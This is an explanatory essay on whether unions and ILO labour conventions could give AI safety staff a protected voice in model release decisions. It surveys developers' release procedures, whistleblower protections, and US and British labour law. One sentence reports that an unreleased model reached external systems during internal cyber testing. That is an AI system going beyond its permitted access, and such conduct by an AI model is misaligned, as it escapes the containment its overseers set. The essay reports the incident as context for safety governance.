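# Collective bargaining as a model for giving AI safety staff a protected say over model releases

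## What would a negotiated voice over releases mean, and what say do safety staff have now?

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and an organisation that represents its workers, aimed at reaching a binding agreement. It usually covers pay, hours and working conditions. In the 2020s, a few people worried about the dangers of advanced AI began to ask whether it could also give safety staff at AI developers a protected say over which models their employers release, and when.

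Safety staff are the employees who test models for dangerous behaviour, design safeguards, or advise on whether a model is safe to release. A release decision is a developer's decision to make a model available, whether for use inside the company or for sale to the public, including when and on what conditions. Internal use matters because developers use their strongest models for their own code and research before customers see them, so a model can do harm without ever going on sale. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). That decision concerned release to the public, and how far Anthropic's own staff continue to use such models is a separate decision.

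In labour law, a bargaining unit is the defined group of jobs for which a union negotiates, such as a hospital's nurses but not its surgeons or cleaners. Recognition is the employer's acceptance that a particular union negotiates for that unit. Some employers grant it voluntarily. If an employer refuses, a public body such as Britain's Central Arbitration Committee or the US National Labor Relations Board can sometimes order it. Without recognition, workers may still join a union and complain through it, but the employer is generally free not to bargain.

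### What the proposal would borrow

Labour law offers safety staff three separable things: protection from dismissal, independent representation, and an employer's duty to negotiate.

The weaker form of protection is a ban on anti-union discrimination, under which an employer may not dismiss or otherwise harm workers because they belong to a union or act through it. The stronger form is a just cause term, which many union contracts add. It allows the employer to dismiss someone only for a proven, sufficient reason, usually with review by an arbitrator. A safety engineer with both protections could object to a release and expect to keep the job, but the employer would not have to consider the objection.

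Independent representation means that workers choose who speaks for them and the employer may not set up, fund or control their organisation. An internal safety committee lacks this independence if the developer appoints, promotes and replaces its members, even if they are excellent people. They may still speak their minds, but the developer's power over their jobs gives them a reason to be careful.

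An employer that has recognised a union must also meet it and bargain seriously over certain subjects. Whether release decisions could be one of those subjects is a hard legal question. The employer does not have to agree to what the union proposes, so even at its strongest, collective bargaining would guarantee safety staff only a hearing, plus whatever they won in negotiation. They would have a veto over releases only if the company signed an agreement that gave them one.

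Suppose all three were in place at some developer. Its safety staff might ask for a minimum number of days to test each model, a right to send a written objection to the board, a short delay while somebody outside the chain of command considers it, and a promise that nobody loses a job or a bonus for objecting. The company might accept the testing time and the promise but refuse the rest. In the United States at least, it could not then unilaterally withdraw what it had accepted while the contract ran. That is the main difference from developers' current arrangements, which are company policies.

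### Who decides on a release today

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety staff supply evidence and advice, and senior management or a governance body decides whether to release a model. The companies differ in how far up the hierarchy dissenting views are reported, and in who can stop a release that management wants.

OpenAI decides on releases under its *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May, in a separate document on its compliance with Californian and European law, that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI's announcement of the current version, a Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends to the company's leadership whether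 the model is safe enough to deploy. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. Leadership can approve or reject its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

So at OpenAI, the power to hold back a release belongs to board members. The framework also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". This rule does not stop a release automatically, because leadership decides whether the risks have been sufficiently minimized, after hearing from the advisory group.

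In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating from the company, and said that release required stronger safeguards. OpenAI can evidently slow itself down. But the *Financial Times* reported that summer that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, as Constantin set out in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Whichever account is right, management had the power to decide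 how the team was organised.

Anthropic has the more detailed procedure. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, in-house experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. The company then asks staff across the company for comments, especially on weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment that depends on it. They then send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions.

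This is a better channel for dissent than most companies offer. A tester's written criticism reaches the directors, though normally after the decision, and many colleagues can check the report against what they know. The reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model, so staff comment has no set time before a given launch. The officer's duties include approving individual deployments. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval beforehand in one case, when Anthropic's argument for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, meaning the claim that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. Since April the Trust has also been able to call for an outside review of a report, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

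Anthropic has rewritten the policy more than once. The original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how a substantially different text replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That is a serious argument, and some safety staff may well agree with it. But employees have no formal part in changing the policy, including any who took the job because of the promise to pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. Nine months after the February rewrite, the company did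 pause general releases, again by its own choice.

Google DeepMind's procedure is the Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025. Staff test for "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. If a model reaches one, they prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The 2025 version extended such reviews to some large deployments inside Google. The people who write a safety case have some power, because they can decline to argue that a model is safe, but they have no vote on the case.

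### What an employee who objects can do

Safety staff who object to a release ordinarily do so inside the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to escalate AI safety concerns that discussion has failed to settle, and it forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating the person who spoke up. It also states that retaliation does not include "honest feedback or performance management". An engineer whose objections delay a launch and who then gets a poor rating for being slow will find it hard to show whether the rating was retaliation or performance management. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who report, lets them report anonymously, and gives them a choice of recipients. But its process is for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it offers little to someone who tested a model and considers its release dangerous even though it follows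 the policy.

Safety staff's legal footing is also weak. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, points out that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company says so, and that American technology companies usually employ people at will, so they can fire them at any time for almost any reason. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure shows that keeping a complaint inside the company does not guarantee protection from retaliation. It does not measure the risk, because most people probably raise a concern internally first and would make up most of the cases even if doing so were fairly safe.

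A few researchers gain much more influence by informal means. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, describes a small elite whose members criticise their employers in public and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Competition for them has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their influence comes from being hard to replace, so a mid-level evaluator who finds a fault in a model the week before launch does not have it.

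Employees can also write open letters. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of AI companies, including people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed one titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked the companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let workers raise concerns anonymously (Stars and Stripes, 2024). In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition urging the US government to support ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development, according to OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026). Fortune (2026), writing about what appears to be the same statement, noted that it did not ask any company to slow down for the time being. That may be part of why so many people could sign it, since it was addressed to the government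 and no employer had to reply.

Disclosure means reporting facts to a regulator or the public. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* sets out the 2024 letter's demands and its argument that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry safety staff involve nothing illegal. Protections have improved since then. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, OpenAI has published its policy with an assurance that staff may make protected disclosures, and Anthropic has committed not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But disclosure doesn't give the employee any part in the release decision. Its effect depends on whether the recipient has the power to stop a release and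 the time to use it.

The last option is to resign, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did publicly in September 2026. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Within a week the resignation was at the centre of a long article in *Time*, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026). Resigning publicly can draw a lot of attention, but it can influence releases only once, because someone who has left no longer sees the test results or attends the meetings, and the employer can hire a replacement with fewer doubts. Those who leave often give up unvested shares as well, and a foreign employee may lose a work visa.

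Employees may have more influence over a developer before they join it than after. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. This is an executive's account of his own company's recruiting, so it calls for some caution. If it is roughly right, developers respond to what safety-minded people want while those people can still choose an employer. Bargaining would be a way for safety staff to keep some of that influence after they join.

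### Where the idea comes from, and two versions of it

The basic argument for organising is that a lone researcher who objects to a release takes all the risk and has little influence on the company, whereas fifty who object together are harder to ignore and much harder to replace. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield treated AI researchers partly as workers who bargain with their employers. Belfield found that they had had some successes, partly because their skills were in demand, but left open whether that demand would last. Participants in *Unions for AI safety?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered unions directly and raised several of the objections that still stand. The writer Scott Alexander, in an essay of November 2026, and a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff have also proposed that staff organise. A related idea, which doesn't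 require a union, is for staff to pledge jointly to resign if their company crosses a stated line.

These proposals can mean two different organisations. One is a union of all the staff at a developer, or at least all the technical staff. It would have many members, and a strike would hurt the developer. Existing efforts among technology workers are closer to this model. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* profiles an organiser of the Tech Workers Coalition, a product manager at Google who was concerned about the use of the company's technology in Gaza. The coalition wants better working conditions and a say over what its members build. The staff of Google DeepMind in London who sought a union in 2026 were also concerned about military contracts. In such a union, release safety would be one cause among several. Most members would not be safety staff, many would own shares that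 gain from a quick launch, and a majority might vote for speed. The risks of a released model fall mostly on outsiders, and one participant in the forum discussion observed that workers commonly act on dangers to themselves but much less often on harms to outsiders, such as pollution.

The other organisation would be a body of safety staff alone. Its members would know the test results and would probably agree on more, and it could focus mainly on release decisions. The same participant warned that hiring teams would start to filter out safety-minded people if employers came to see them as slowing the company down. Because the body would be small, this would quickly weaken it. Reorganisation could also weaken it. A bargaining unit consists of defined jobs, so a developer that spreads its evaluators across product teams, for whatever reason, may leave the unit without members.

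## What do the ILO's rules on discrimination and interference require?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. Governments, employers and unions all vote on its treaties, which it calls conventions. A convention binds the states that ratify it but does not directly bind companies, so a safety engineer at Google DeepMind cannot sue the company for breaching one. The engineer has to rely on national law, which may follow the convention closely, loosely or not at all.

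The first four articles of the ILO's *Right to Organise and Collective Bargaining Convention* (1949), or Convention No. 98, deal with protection from dismissal, independent representation and negotiation. On each point, they provide somewhat less than a safety engineer might hope for.

### Convention No. 98, article by article

Article 1 entitles workers to "adequate protection" against anti-union discrimination and gives two examples. An employer may not make a job conditional on staying out of a union or leaving one, and it may not dismiss or "otherwise prejudice" a worker because of union membership or activities. "Otherwise prejudice" is broad enough to include a poor performance rating. It probably also includes cutting off an evaluator's access to unreleased models, which is close to taking away the evaluator's job.

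Article 1 protects a worker's union activities outside working hours, but protects them during working hours only if the employer consents. If an evaluator spent an afternoon before a launch collecting signatures for a union demand for more testing, Article 1 would not protect this without the company's consent, though it would protect the same work done in the evening. This limit is a problem for safety staff, who have the most to object to in the weeks before a launch and probably the fewest free evenings then.

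Article 1 prohibits a developer from rejecting applicants for belonging to a union, but it does not apply if the developer rejects them because they seem likely to slow down releases. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion feared this second kind of screening.

Article 2 protects workers' and employers' organisations from interference by each other. In particular, employers may not promote a workers' organisation under their own domination, or support one "by financial or other means" with the object of controlling it. A developer could therefore lend a union a meeting room, or pay its representatives for the hours they spend in talks, as long as its aim was not to control the union. An improper aim is hard to prove, since a company will rarely write down that it founded a staff body to keep a union out.

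Unions define interference broadly. In a 2013 paper, ITUC, the international trade union confederation, argued that employers must stay out of a worker's decision to join a union, and it called American law an outlier for permitting anti-union speech that is illegal elsewhere. This is an advocate's reading of the ILO rules, but the US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA), as amended, does let employers argue against a union as long as they make no threats and promise no benefits.

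Article 3 obliges states to set up whatever machinery they need to make these rights effective. In Britain, employment tribunals hear claims of anti-union dismissal, and the Certification Officer decides whether a union is independent of the employer. The ILO's supervisory bodies say that "adequate" protection requires quick procedures and penalties heavy enough to deter violations.

Article 4 is the least useful to anyone who wants a say over releases. It requires states to encourage "voluntary negotiation" between employers and workers' organisations, where necessary, so that collective agreements regulate terms and conditions of employment. The duty falls on the state, and an employer's refusal to negotiate does not by itself put the state in breach. An employer's duty to bargain therefore comes from national law, which means the NLRA in the United States and, in Britain, the procedure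 by which the Central Arbitration Committee can order union recognition. National law also largely determines whether any part of a release decision counts as a term or condition of employment.

### The right to form an organisation, and protection for its representatives

Convention No. 98 depends on workers' right to form an organisation, which comes from Convention No. 87, the Freedom of Association and Protection of the Right to Organise Convention of 1948. It allows workers "without distinction whatsoever", including managerial staff, to set up and join organisations "of their own choosing". These organisations may write their own rules, elect their representatives and decide on their activities. Safety staff could therefore form their own organisation rather than having to join a union of all technical workers.

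Article 10 of Convention No. 87 defines an organisation as one that furthers and defends the interests of workers or of employers. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice interpreted the convention's other rights in light of that purpose. A group whose only aim was to protect the public from dangerous models might not meet the definition. It almost certainly would if it also took up its members' workloads, job security and professional standards, so its founders would be wise to write those aims into its rules.

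The ILO's *Workers' Representatives Convention* (1971), No. 135, supplements No. 98 by protecting workers' representatives. An employer may not dismiss or harm them for their status or activities as representatives, provided they keep to the law and existing agreements. They must also have suitable facilities for doing the job promptly. The convention covers union representatives and representatives elected directly by the workforce, if national law or practice recognises them. States must prevent employers from using elected representatives to undermine a union.

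This could help safety staff. A tester is protected when presenting five colleagues' objections to management as their recognised representative, but not when offering a personal opinion on the same model.

### The right to strike

Convention No. 87 does not mention strikes. From 1989 employers' representatives at the ILO disputed the view that it protects the right to strike, and in 2012 the disagreement prevented one of the ILO's supervisory committees from examining any cases. In November 2023 the ILO's executive, the Governing Body, put the question to the International Court of Justice. On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that the convention does protect the right to strike.

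The International Court of Justice started from the text of Article 3, which lets workers' organisations organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes". The Court considered that the ordinary meaning of "activities" can include a strike. It also found that a right to strike fits the convention's purpose of guaranteeing freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions. The drafting history was inconclusive. The Court gave "great weight" to the ILO's supervisory bodies, which over several decades had come to treat the right as protected. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but questions the Court's reasoning.

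The Court described a strike as a temporary stoppage or slowdown by a group of workers to press demands or express grievances. This would probably include evaluators jointly refusing to finish their test reports in launch week. But the Court did not decide the content, scope or conditions of the right, including whether workers may strike over what their employer sells. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association has accepted strikes about problems in the business that directly concern the workers, and has refused to protect purely political ones. It is unclear how the Committee would classify a strike to delay a release. Convention No. 87 also requires workers to respect national law, which in Britain means holding a ballot and giving notice. Workers may not have time for those steps if a launch is only days away.

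The opinion is advisory. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls it a turning point but probably not the end of the dispute. The labour lawyer Paul van der Heijden told the Associated Press (2026) that the opinion would help workers whose actions face a legal challenge. According to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026), the Governing Body was due to consider its next steps in November 2026.

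Britain and the United States, the two governments that matter most to AI developers, gave the Court little help. Britain withdrew its written statement in October 2024, though it spoke at the hearings a year later. The United States withdrew its statement and comments in September 2025. In *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, Novitz and Hendy (2026) criticise how both the Sunak and Starmer governments approached the right to strike and the ILO's supervisory bodies.

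### How the conventions bind Britain and the United States

Britain has ratified all three conventions. It ratified No. 87 in 1949 and was the first country to ratify No. 98, in 1950. The ILO registered its ratification of No. 135 in March 1973. The United States has ratified none of the three. President Truman sent No. 87 to the Senate in 1949, but the Senate has never voted on it.

British courts do not apply a treaty directly until Parliament puts it into an Act. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 forbids dismissal for union membership or activities, with much the same limit as Article 1 on activities during working hours. The conventions also affect British law through the European Court of Human Rights, which takes them into account. In *Wilson and National Union of Journalists v United Kingdom* (2002), the court held that Britain had wrongly let employers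 offer better pay to staff who gave up union representation, and Parliament later banned such offers. A developer in London with a recognised union could not lawfully offer its testers extra shares to drop out of collective bargaining. Because AI companies can afford very large offers, this protection may be worth more to safety staff than to most workers.

States must report on how they apply the conventions they ratify. The Committee of Experts, a group of twenty independent experts, reads these reports together with comments from unions and employers. It publishes an "observation" on serious problems and sends a "direct request" on technical points or when it needs more information. A second committee, made up of governments, employers and workers, then discusses selected cases in public. Unions can also file a formal representation against a state, and one ratifying state can file a complaint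 against another. If a state ignores the findings of a commission of inquiry, the Governing Body can recommend further action to the ILO's annual conference, as it has against Myanmar and Belarus. None of these bodies can fine a developer or reinstate a dismissed engineer.

The United States avoids most of this supervision because it has not ratified the relevant conventions. One reason is conflict with its domestic law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Labor Organization (ILO)*, written when the ILO counted eight conventions as fundamental, reported that the country had ratified two of them and that a presidential panel had found conflicts with federal or state law in five. USCIB, an American business association, acknowledges that every ILO member must still respect and promote the rights in the ILO's constitution that underlie the core conventions, whether or not it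 has ratified those conventions.

The Committee on Freedom of Association hears complaints about breaches of that duty. Under the procedures in the ILO's *Compendium of rules applicable to the Governing Body* (2021), a complaint can concern any member state, whether or not it has ratified the conventions on freedom of association. When a complaint involves a private employer, the Committee examines whether the government has secured the free exercise of union rights on its territory. Complainants need not go to the national courts first, although the Committee may wait for a pending judgment.

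Complaints must come from an organisation or a government, and temporary groupings do not qualify. A lone evaluator could not bring one, and signing the July 2026 petition would not by itself entitle employees to do so. A small association of safety staff might be able to, even without official recognition, if it had a lasting existence and a direct interest in the matter.

The Committee can recommend changes, but the state does not have to make them. In 1991, in a case brought by the American union federation AFL-CIO, the Committee found that workers do not really have a right to strike if their employer may lawfully replace them permanently. American employers may still do this in many strikes over pay or conditions. Safety staff who stopped work to delay a release would run the same risk, and they could not count on a favourable ILO finding to get their jobs back.

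The United States also influences the ILO through the agency's budget. It is supposed to provide 22 per cent of that budget and owed about $328 million at the end of May 2026, according to Reuters' *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* (2026). A staff member told Reuters that the agency might have to cut 120 positions by January.

### A safety council that the developer creates

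Suppose a developer sets up a safety council. The developer writes the charter, picks the members from among its evaluators, pays for their time and asks for their advice before each release. Would this break Article 2 of Convention No. 98?

A company council that advises management on models probably does not breach Article 2 by itself, because the article protects workers' organisations and the council does not exist to defend workers' interests. That changes if the company presents the council as the staff's representative or creates it to head off a union. Costa Rica offers a rough precedent. Many workplaces there have had "solidarist associations", which are savings and welfare bodies funded partly by employers. The Committee on Freedom of Association did not object to their existence, but asked the government to keep them out of union functions such as collective bargaining.

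American law is stricter in one respect. Section 8(a)(2) of the NLRA makes it unlawful for an employer to "dominate or interfere with the formation or administration of any labor organization", or to give it financial or other support, whatever the employer's motive. In a 1939 case about the Newport News shipyard, the Supreme Court ruled against a company-controlled representation plan even though the workers seemed content with it. Congress had written the section with such plans in mind, because many employers had set them up in the early 1930s to keep outside unions away.

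The section's reach depends on what counts as a "labor organization". The NLRA's definition includes any committee that employees take part in and that exists at least partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. The committee doesn't need members, dues or a name. A committee made up entirely of managers is outside the definition, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, probably is too.

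The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) applied the definition to staff committees in *Electromation* (1992). Electromation, a small non-union manufacturer of electrical parts in Indiana, faced staff complaints about pay and attendance rules. Management responded by creating five "action committees" on subjects including absenteeism, smoking and bonuses. It set their tasks, limited their size and put managers on them. The Board found that the committees were labor organizations and that the company dominated them, without needing to find that the company had planned to defeat a union. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1994.

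A year later, in a case about the chemical company DuPont, the Board explained that "dealing" means a group of employees makes proposals over time and management accepts or rejects them. Brainstorming sessions that only collect ideas do not count. The committees that DuPont had to dissolve included several on workplace safety, so working on a worthy subject does not make a committee lawful.

The Board reached the opposite conclusion in *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001). At the company's can factory in Texas, teams of employees decided many questions of production, training, safety and discipline, and could stop a production line. The plant manager could overrule them but rarely did. The Board held that the teams were not labor organizations, because they were exercising authority that management had delegated to them and so were not dealing with management.

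Under these precedents, the NLRB would probably treat the main designs for a safety council as follows. It has not ruled on a release council at an AI developer. The table assumes that the NLRA covers the staff involved.

| Design | Under section 8(a)(2) | Independent of the employer? |
|---|---|---|
| Company-appointed panel that advises only on the safety of models | Probably lawful, because its subject is the product | No |
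| Company-appointed panel that also makes proposals on workloads, bonuses or retaliation | Probably unlawful, as in *Electromation* | No |
| Council whose members staff elect, but whose charter and agenda the company controls, and which makes proposals on working conditions | Probably unlawful, because elections do not remove the company's control | No |
| Company council with real power to hold back a release | Probably lawful, on the reasoning in *Crown Cork & Seal* | No |
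| Association that safety staff found, run and pay for themselves | Lawful | Yes |
| Joint council under a union contract, with the union choosing the staff members | Lawful | Yes, as far as the union's members are concerned |

Product decisions would be hard to separate from working conditions. An advisory panel that asks for two more weeks to test a model is proposing a condition of release, but also a change to the testers' deadlines and workload. A promise that nobody will lose a bonus for objecting concerns pay. A company-run council could therefore stay safely within the law by avoiding the protections that would let its members speak freely.

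American employers have long complained that section 8(a)(2) discourages useful cooperation with staff. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to relax it, but President Clinton vetoed the bill. The employers have a point about AI safety, where a good in-house panel is better than none. The argument for keeping the rule is that management could otherwise present a committee it controls as speaking for the staff, and a developer facing public criticism over a release would have a strong reason to do that. The section still allows ordinary cooperation, such as letting staff meet with management during paid hours.

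In Britain a developer may set up a staff council and discuss any subject with it, but the law withholds certain rights from bodies that lack independence. Only an independent union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee to order recognition, and the ban on dismissal for union membership covers members of independent unions. Under the 1992 Act a union is not independent if the employer controls it, or if it is "liable to interference" because of the employer's support. The courts have read "liable to" as meaning vulnerable to, so a union that depends on the company for its offices, staff and money can fail the test even if the company has never interfered.

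An in-house staff association can also block a union from gaining recognition. In 2012, after a pharmacists' union had asked the retail chain Boots for recognition, Boots signed an agreement with an in-house association that was not independent. The agreement left out pay and hours, but it was enough to block the union's application under the law at the time, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2017. The union won recognition in 2019, after pharmacists voted to end the association's agreement.

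A company council with power to hold back a release would give safety staff the most direct influence, but management could abolish it on its own. An association of their own would not have that weakness, but it would begin with no power over releases. A union contract could give staff a power over releases that management couldn't revoke on its own, if the developer agreed to it.

### What the conventions leave out

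Article 1 of Convention No. 98 protects union membership and union activity. It does not generally protect an evaluator who is dismissed after writing a memo arguing that a model is too dangerous to release, however sound the memo is. The evaluator is protected only if the memo was part of union work or the real reason for the dismissal was union membership.

Two other ILO conventions come closer to covering AI safety staff. The Termination of Employment Convention of 1982, No. 158, allows dismissal only for a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct or with the needs of the business, and lets the worker appeal to an impartial body. This resembles a just cause term, though a developer could try to cite conduct as the reason for dismissing a difficult evaluator. Neither Britain nor the United States has ratified the convention. The Occupational Safety and Health Convention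 of 1981, No. 155, protects workers who leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their own life or health in imminent and serious danger. AI evaluators are seldom in such danger, because the people at risk from a released model mostly work elsewhere.

None of these conventions gives workers a right to decide what their employer sells, but Convention No. 98 does not forbid a union and a developer from agreeing on a role for safety staff in model releases.

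## Which safety staff would be allowed to bargain?

The NLRA gives bargaining rights to "employees", and American law excludes supervisors, managers and some confidential staff from that category. Human Rights Watch's *US Labor Board's Supervisor Ruling Violates Worker Rights* (2006) points out that employers are also free to fire supervisors for trying to organise. At an AI developer, the safety staff with the most influence over releases often lead teams, sit on review committees or hold an officer's title, so the exclusions could keep out the people a safety union would most want.

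### Supervisors

The Supreme Court confirmed in 1947 that foremen at the Packard Motor Car Company could organise, and Congress excluded supervisors from the NLRA later that year. Section 2(11) lists twelve powers over other employees, including hiring, promoting, disciplining, assigning and "responsibly" directing them. Anyone who holds one of these powers, or makes effective recommendations about its use, is a supervisor if they hold that authority in the employer's interest and need independent judgment to use it.

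In *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001), the Supreme Court made this exclusion harder for professionals to avoid. The NLRB had held that nurses who used ordinary professional judgment to direct less skilled staff were not exercising independent judgment. The Court rejected that exception because the test is how much discretion people have, whether professional or technical. A safety engineer who assigns work therefore cannot avoid the exclusion by showing that every choice was technical.

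The National Labor Relations Board then defined the main terms in *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc.* (2006), a case about charge nurses, who oversaw a hospital unit during a shift for an extra $1.50 an hour. The Board held that assigning means giving someone a place, a time or significant overall duties. Telling a colleague which task to do first does not count. People responsibly direct others if they have authority to correct the work and may face consequences themselves when it is bad. Their judgment is not independent if detailed instructions or a union contract dictate the choice, or if there is only one obvious choice. The Board found that twelve permanent charge nurses were supervisors because they used their own judgment to match nurses to patients. Nurses who took turns in the role stayed in the bargaining unit because the hospital had not proved that they did so regularly enough.

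### Managers and confidential staff

The NLRA does not explicitly exclude managers. The Supreme Court inferred an exclusion in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about an aerospace company's parts buyers. It held that managers are people who form and carry out their employer's policies, even if they have nothing to do with labour relations. The Board later decided that the buyers were not managers, so whether someone counts as a manager depends a good deal on the details of their job.

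In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Court extended the exclusion to professors by five votes to four. Yeshiva's faculty largely decided which courses to offer, how to teach them and which students to admit and graduate. The Court reasoned that, in industrial terms, the faculty determined "the product to be produced, the terms upon which it will be offered" and the customers, which comes close to describing a release decision. Yeshiva's administration could overrule the faculty but rarely did, and the Court gave that veto power little weight.

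The Court also said that professionals who use their judgment on projects their employer assigns them remain employees. It cited with approval earlier Board rulings that even architects and engineers who led project teams were employees.

In *Pacific Lutheran University* (2014), the Board set out what a university must prove to exclude its faculty from bargaining. The Board looks mainly at who controls academic programmes, enrolment and finances, and gives less weight to control of academic policy and staffing. Faculty recommendations count as control only if the administration almost always follows them.

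The exclusion of confidential employees covers only people who assist the managers responsible for labour relations, or who regularly see the company's plans for bargaining. The Supreme Court accepted this test in 1981. It excludes the assistant to the executive who negotiates with the union, for example. Knowing about an unreleased model, or about a serious flaw in its safeguards, does not make someone a confidential employee, so a tester with access to the company's most secret model can be in the unit.

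### Four safety jobs

An evaluator who runs tests and writes up the results is almost certainly an employee. The work takes a lot of judgment, but about models, not other staff. Running a hundred AI agents does not make an evaluator a supervisor, because section 2(11) concerns power over employees. Writing a report that persuades management to delay a launch is still ordinary professional work.

The lead of a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, may or may not count as a supervisor, depending on the lead's duties. A lead who weighs each tester's skills to decide who will spend the next three months testing for biological weapons risks is probably assigning work with independent judgment under the *Oakwood* definitions, which makes the lead a supervisor. A lead is not exercising that kind of judgment when asking a colleague to rerun a failed test tonight, dividing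 the work equally, or giving the Chinese-language tests to the only tester who reads Chinese. If a lead's performance ratings directly determine bonuses, the company can also argue that the lead is a supervisor because the lead effectively recommends rewards.

A member of a committee that advises on releases may have no power over other staff. To exclude that member from bargaining, the developer would then have to show that the member is a manager. By analogy with *Pacific Lutheran*, this would depend on how executives treat the committee's advice. The members probably remain employees if executives consider each recommendation afresh and often reject it. They begin to resemble Yeshiva's professors, who were held to be managers, if executives approve nearly all of the committee's recommendations.

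An officer who can veto a release, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is almost certainly a manager, even without a single subordinate.

So the more authority over releases a job carries, the more likely its holder is to lose the right to bargain. Committee members are in the most awkward position, because they can lose their protection if their committee is persuasive. A union could even cause this loss through its own bargaining. In 1982 the Board held that the faculty of a college of osteopathic medicine were managers, even though they had gained their authority through bargaining. If safety staff won a contract that let them vote on each release, the developer might later argue that the contract had made them managers.

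A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that an employer needs some people to act for it, and that an officer who could block a launch during a pay dispute would have a conflict of interest. But the exclusion applies even when no such conflict has arisen, and it takes away protection against dismissal as well as the right to bargain.

A union could partly avoid the problem by negotiating fixed rules instead of powers for its members. If a contract required fourteen days of testing before every release, it would give evaluators no discretion over the release, so there would be little ground for calling them managers. But the rule would be rigid, since fourteen days may be too long for a minor update and much too short for a model with new abilities.

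### Does leading a team make someone a supervisor?

Supporters of organising reply, correctly, that leading a team does not by itself make someone a supervisor under the law. The employer has to prove that a lead is a supervisor, and the National Labor Relations Board looks at what people do, not at their titles. On the day it decided *Oakwood*, the Board ruled that lead workers at the manufacturer Croft Metals and charge nurses at the Golden Crest nursing home were not supervisors. In *Frenchtown Acquisition Company v. NLRB* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld the same finding for charge nurses at another nursing home. Many technical leads at AI developers set a research direction and review code but leave staffing and pay to somebody else, and they would probably keep their bargaining rights.

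The reply is a weaker guide to what a union could rely on. A developer can give its leads real power over who works on what and hold them responsible for the results, and it may have good business reasons to do so. A lead whose status is disputed also does not know whether the NLRA protects them until the Board rules. That uncertainty alone may keep cautious people away from union meetings.

### The ILO's objection

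The ILO's supervisory bodies accept that a country may bar managers and supervisors from other workers' unions, on two conditions. These staff must keep their right under Convention No. 87 to form their own organisations, and the country must not define them so broadly that other unions lose a substantial share of their potential members. American supervisors may legally join a union, but their employer may dismiss them for it.

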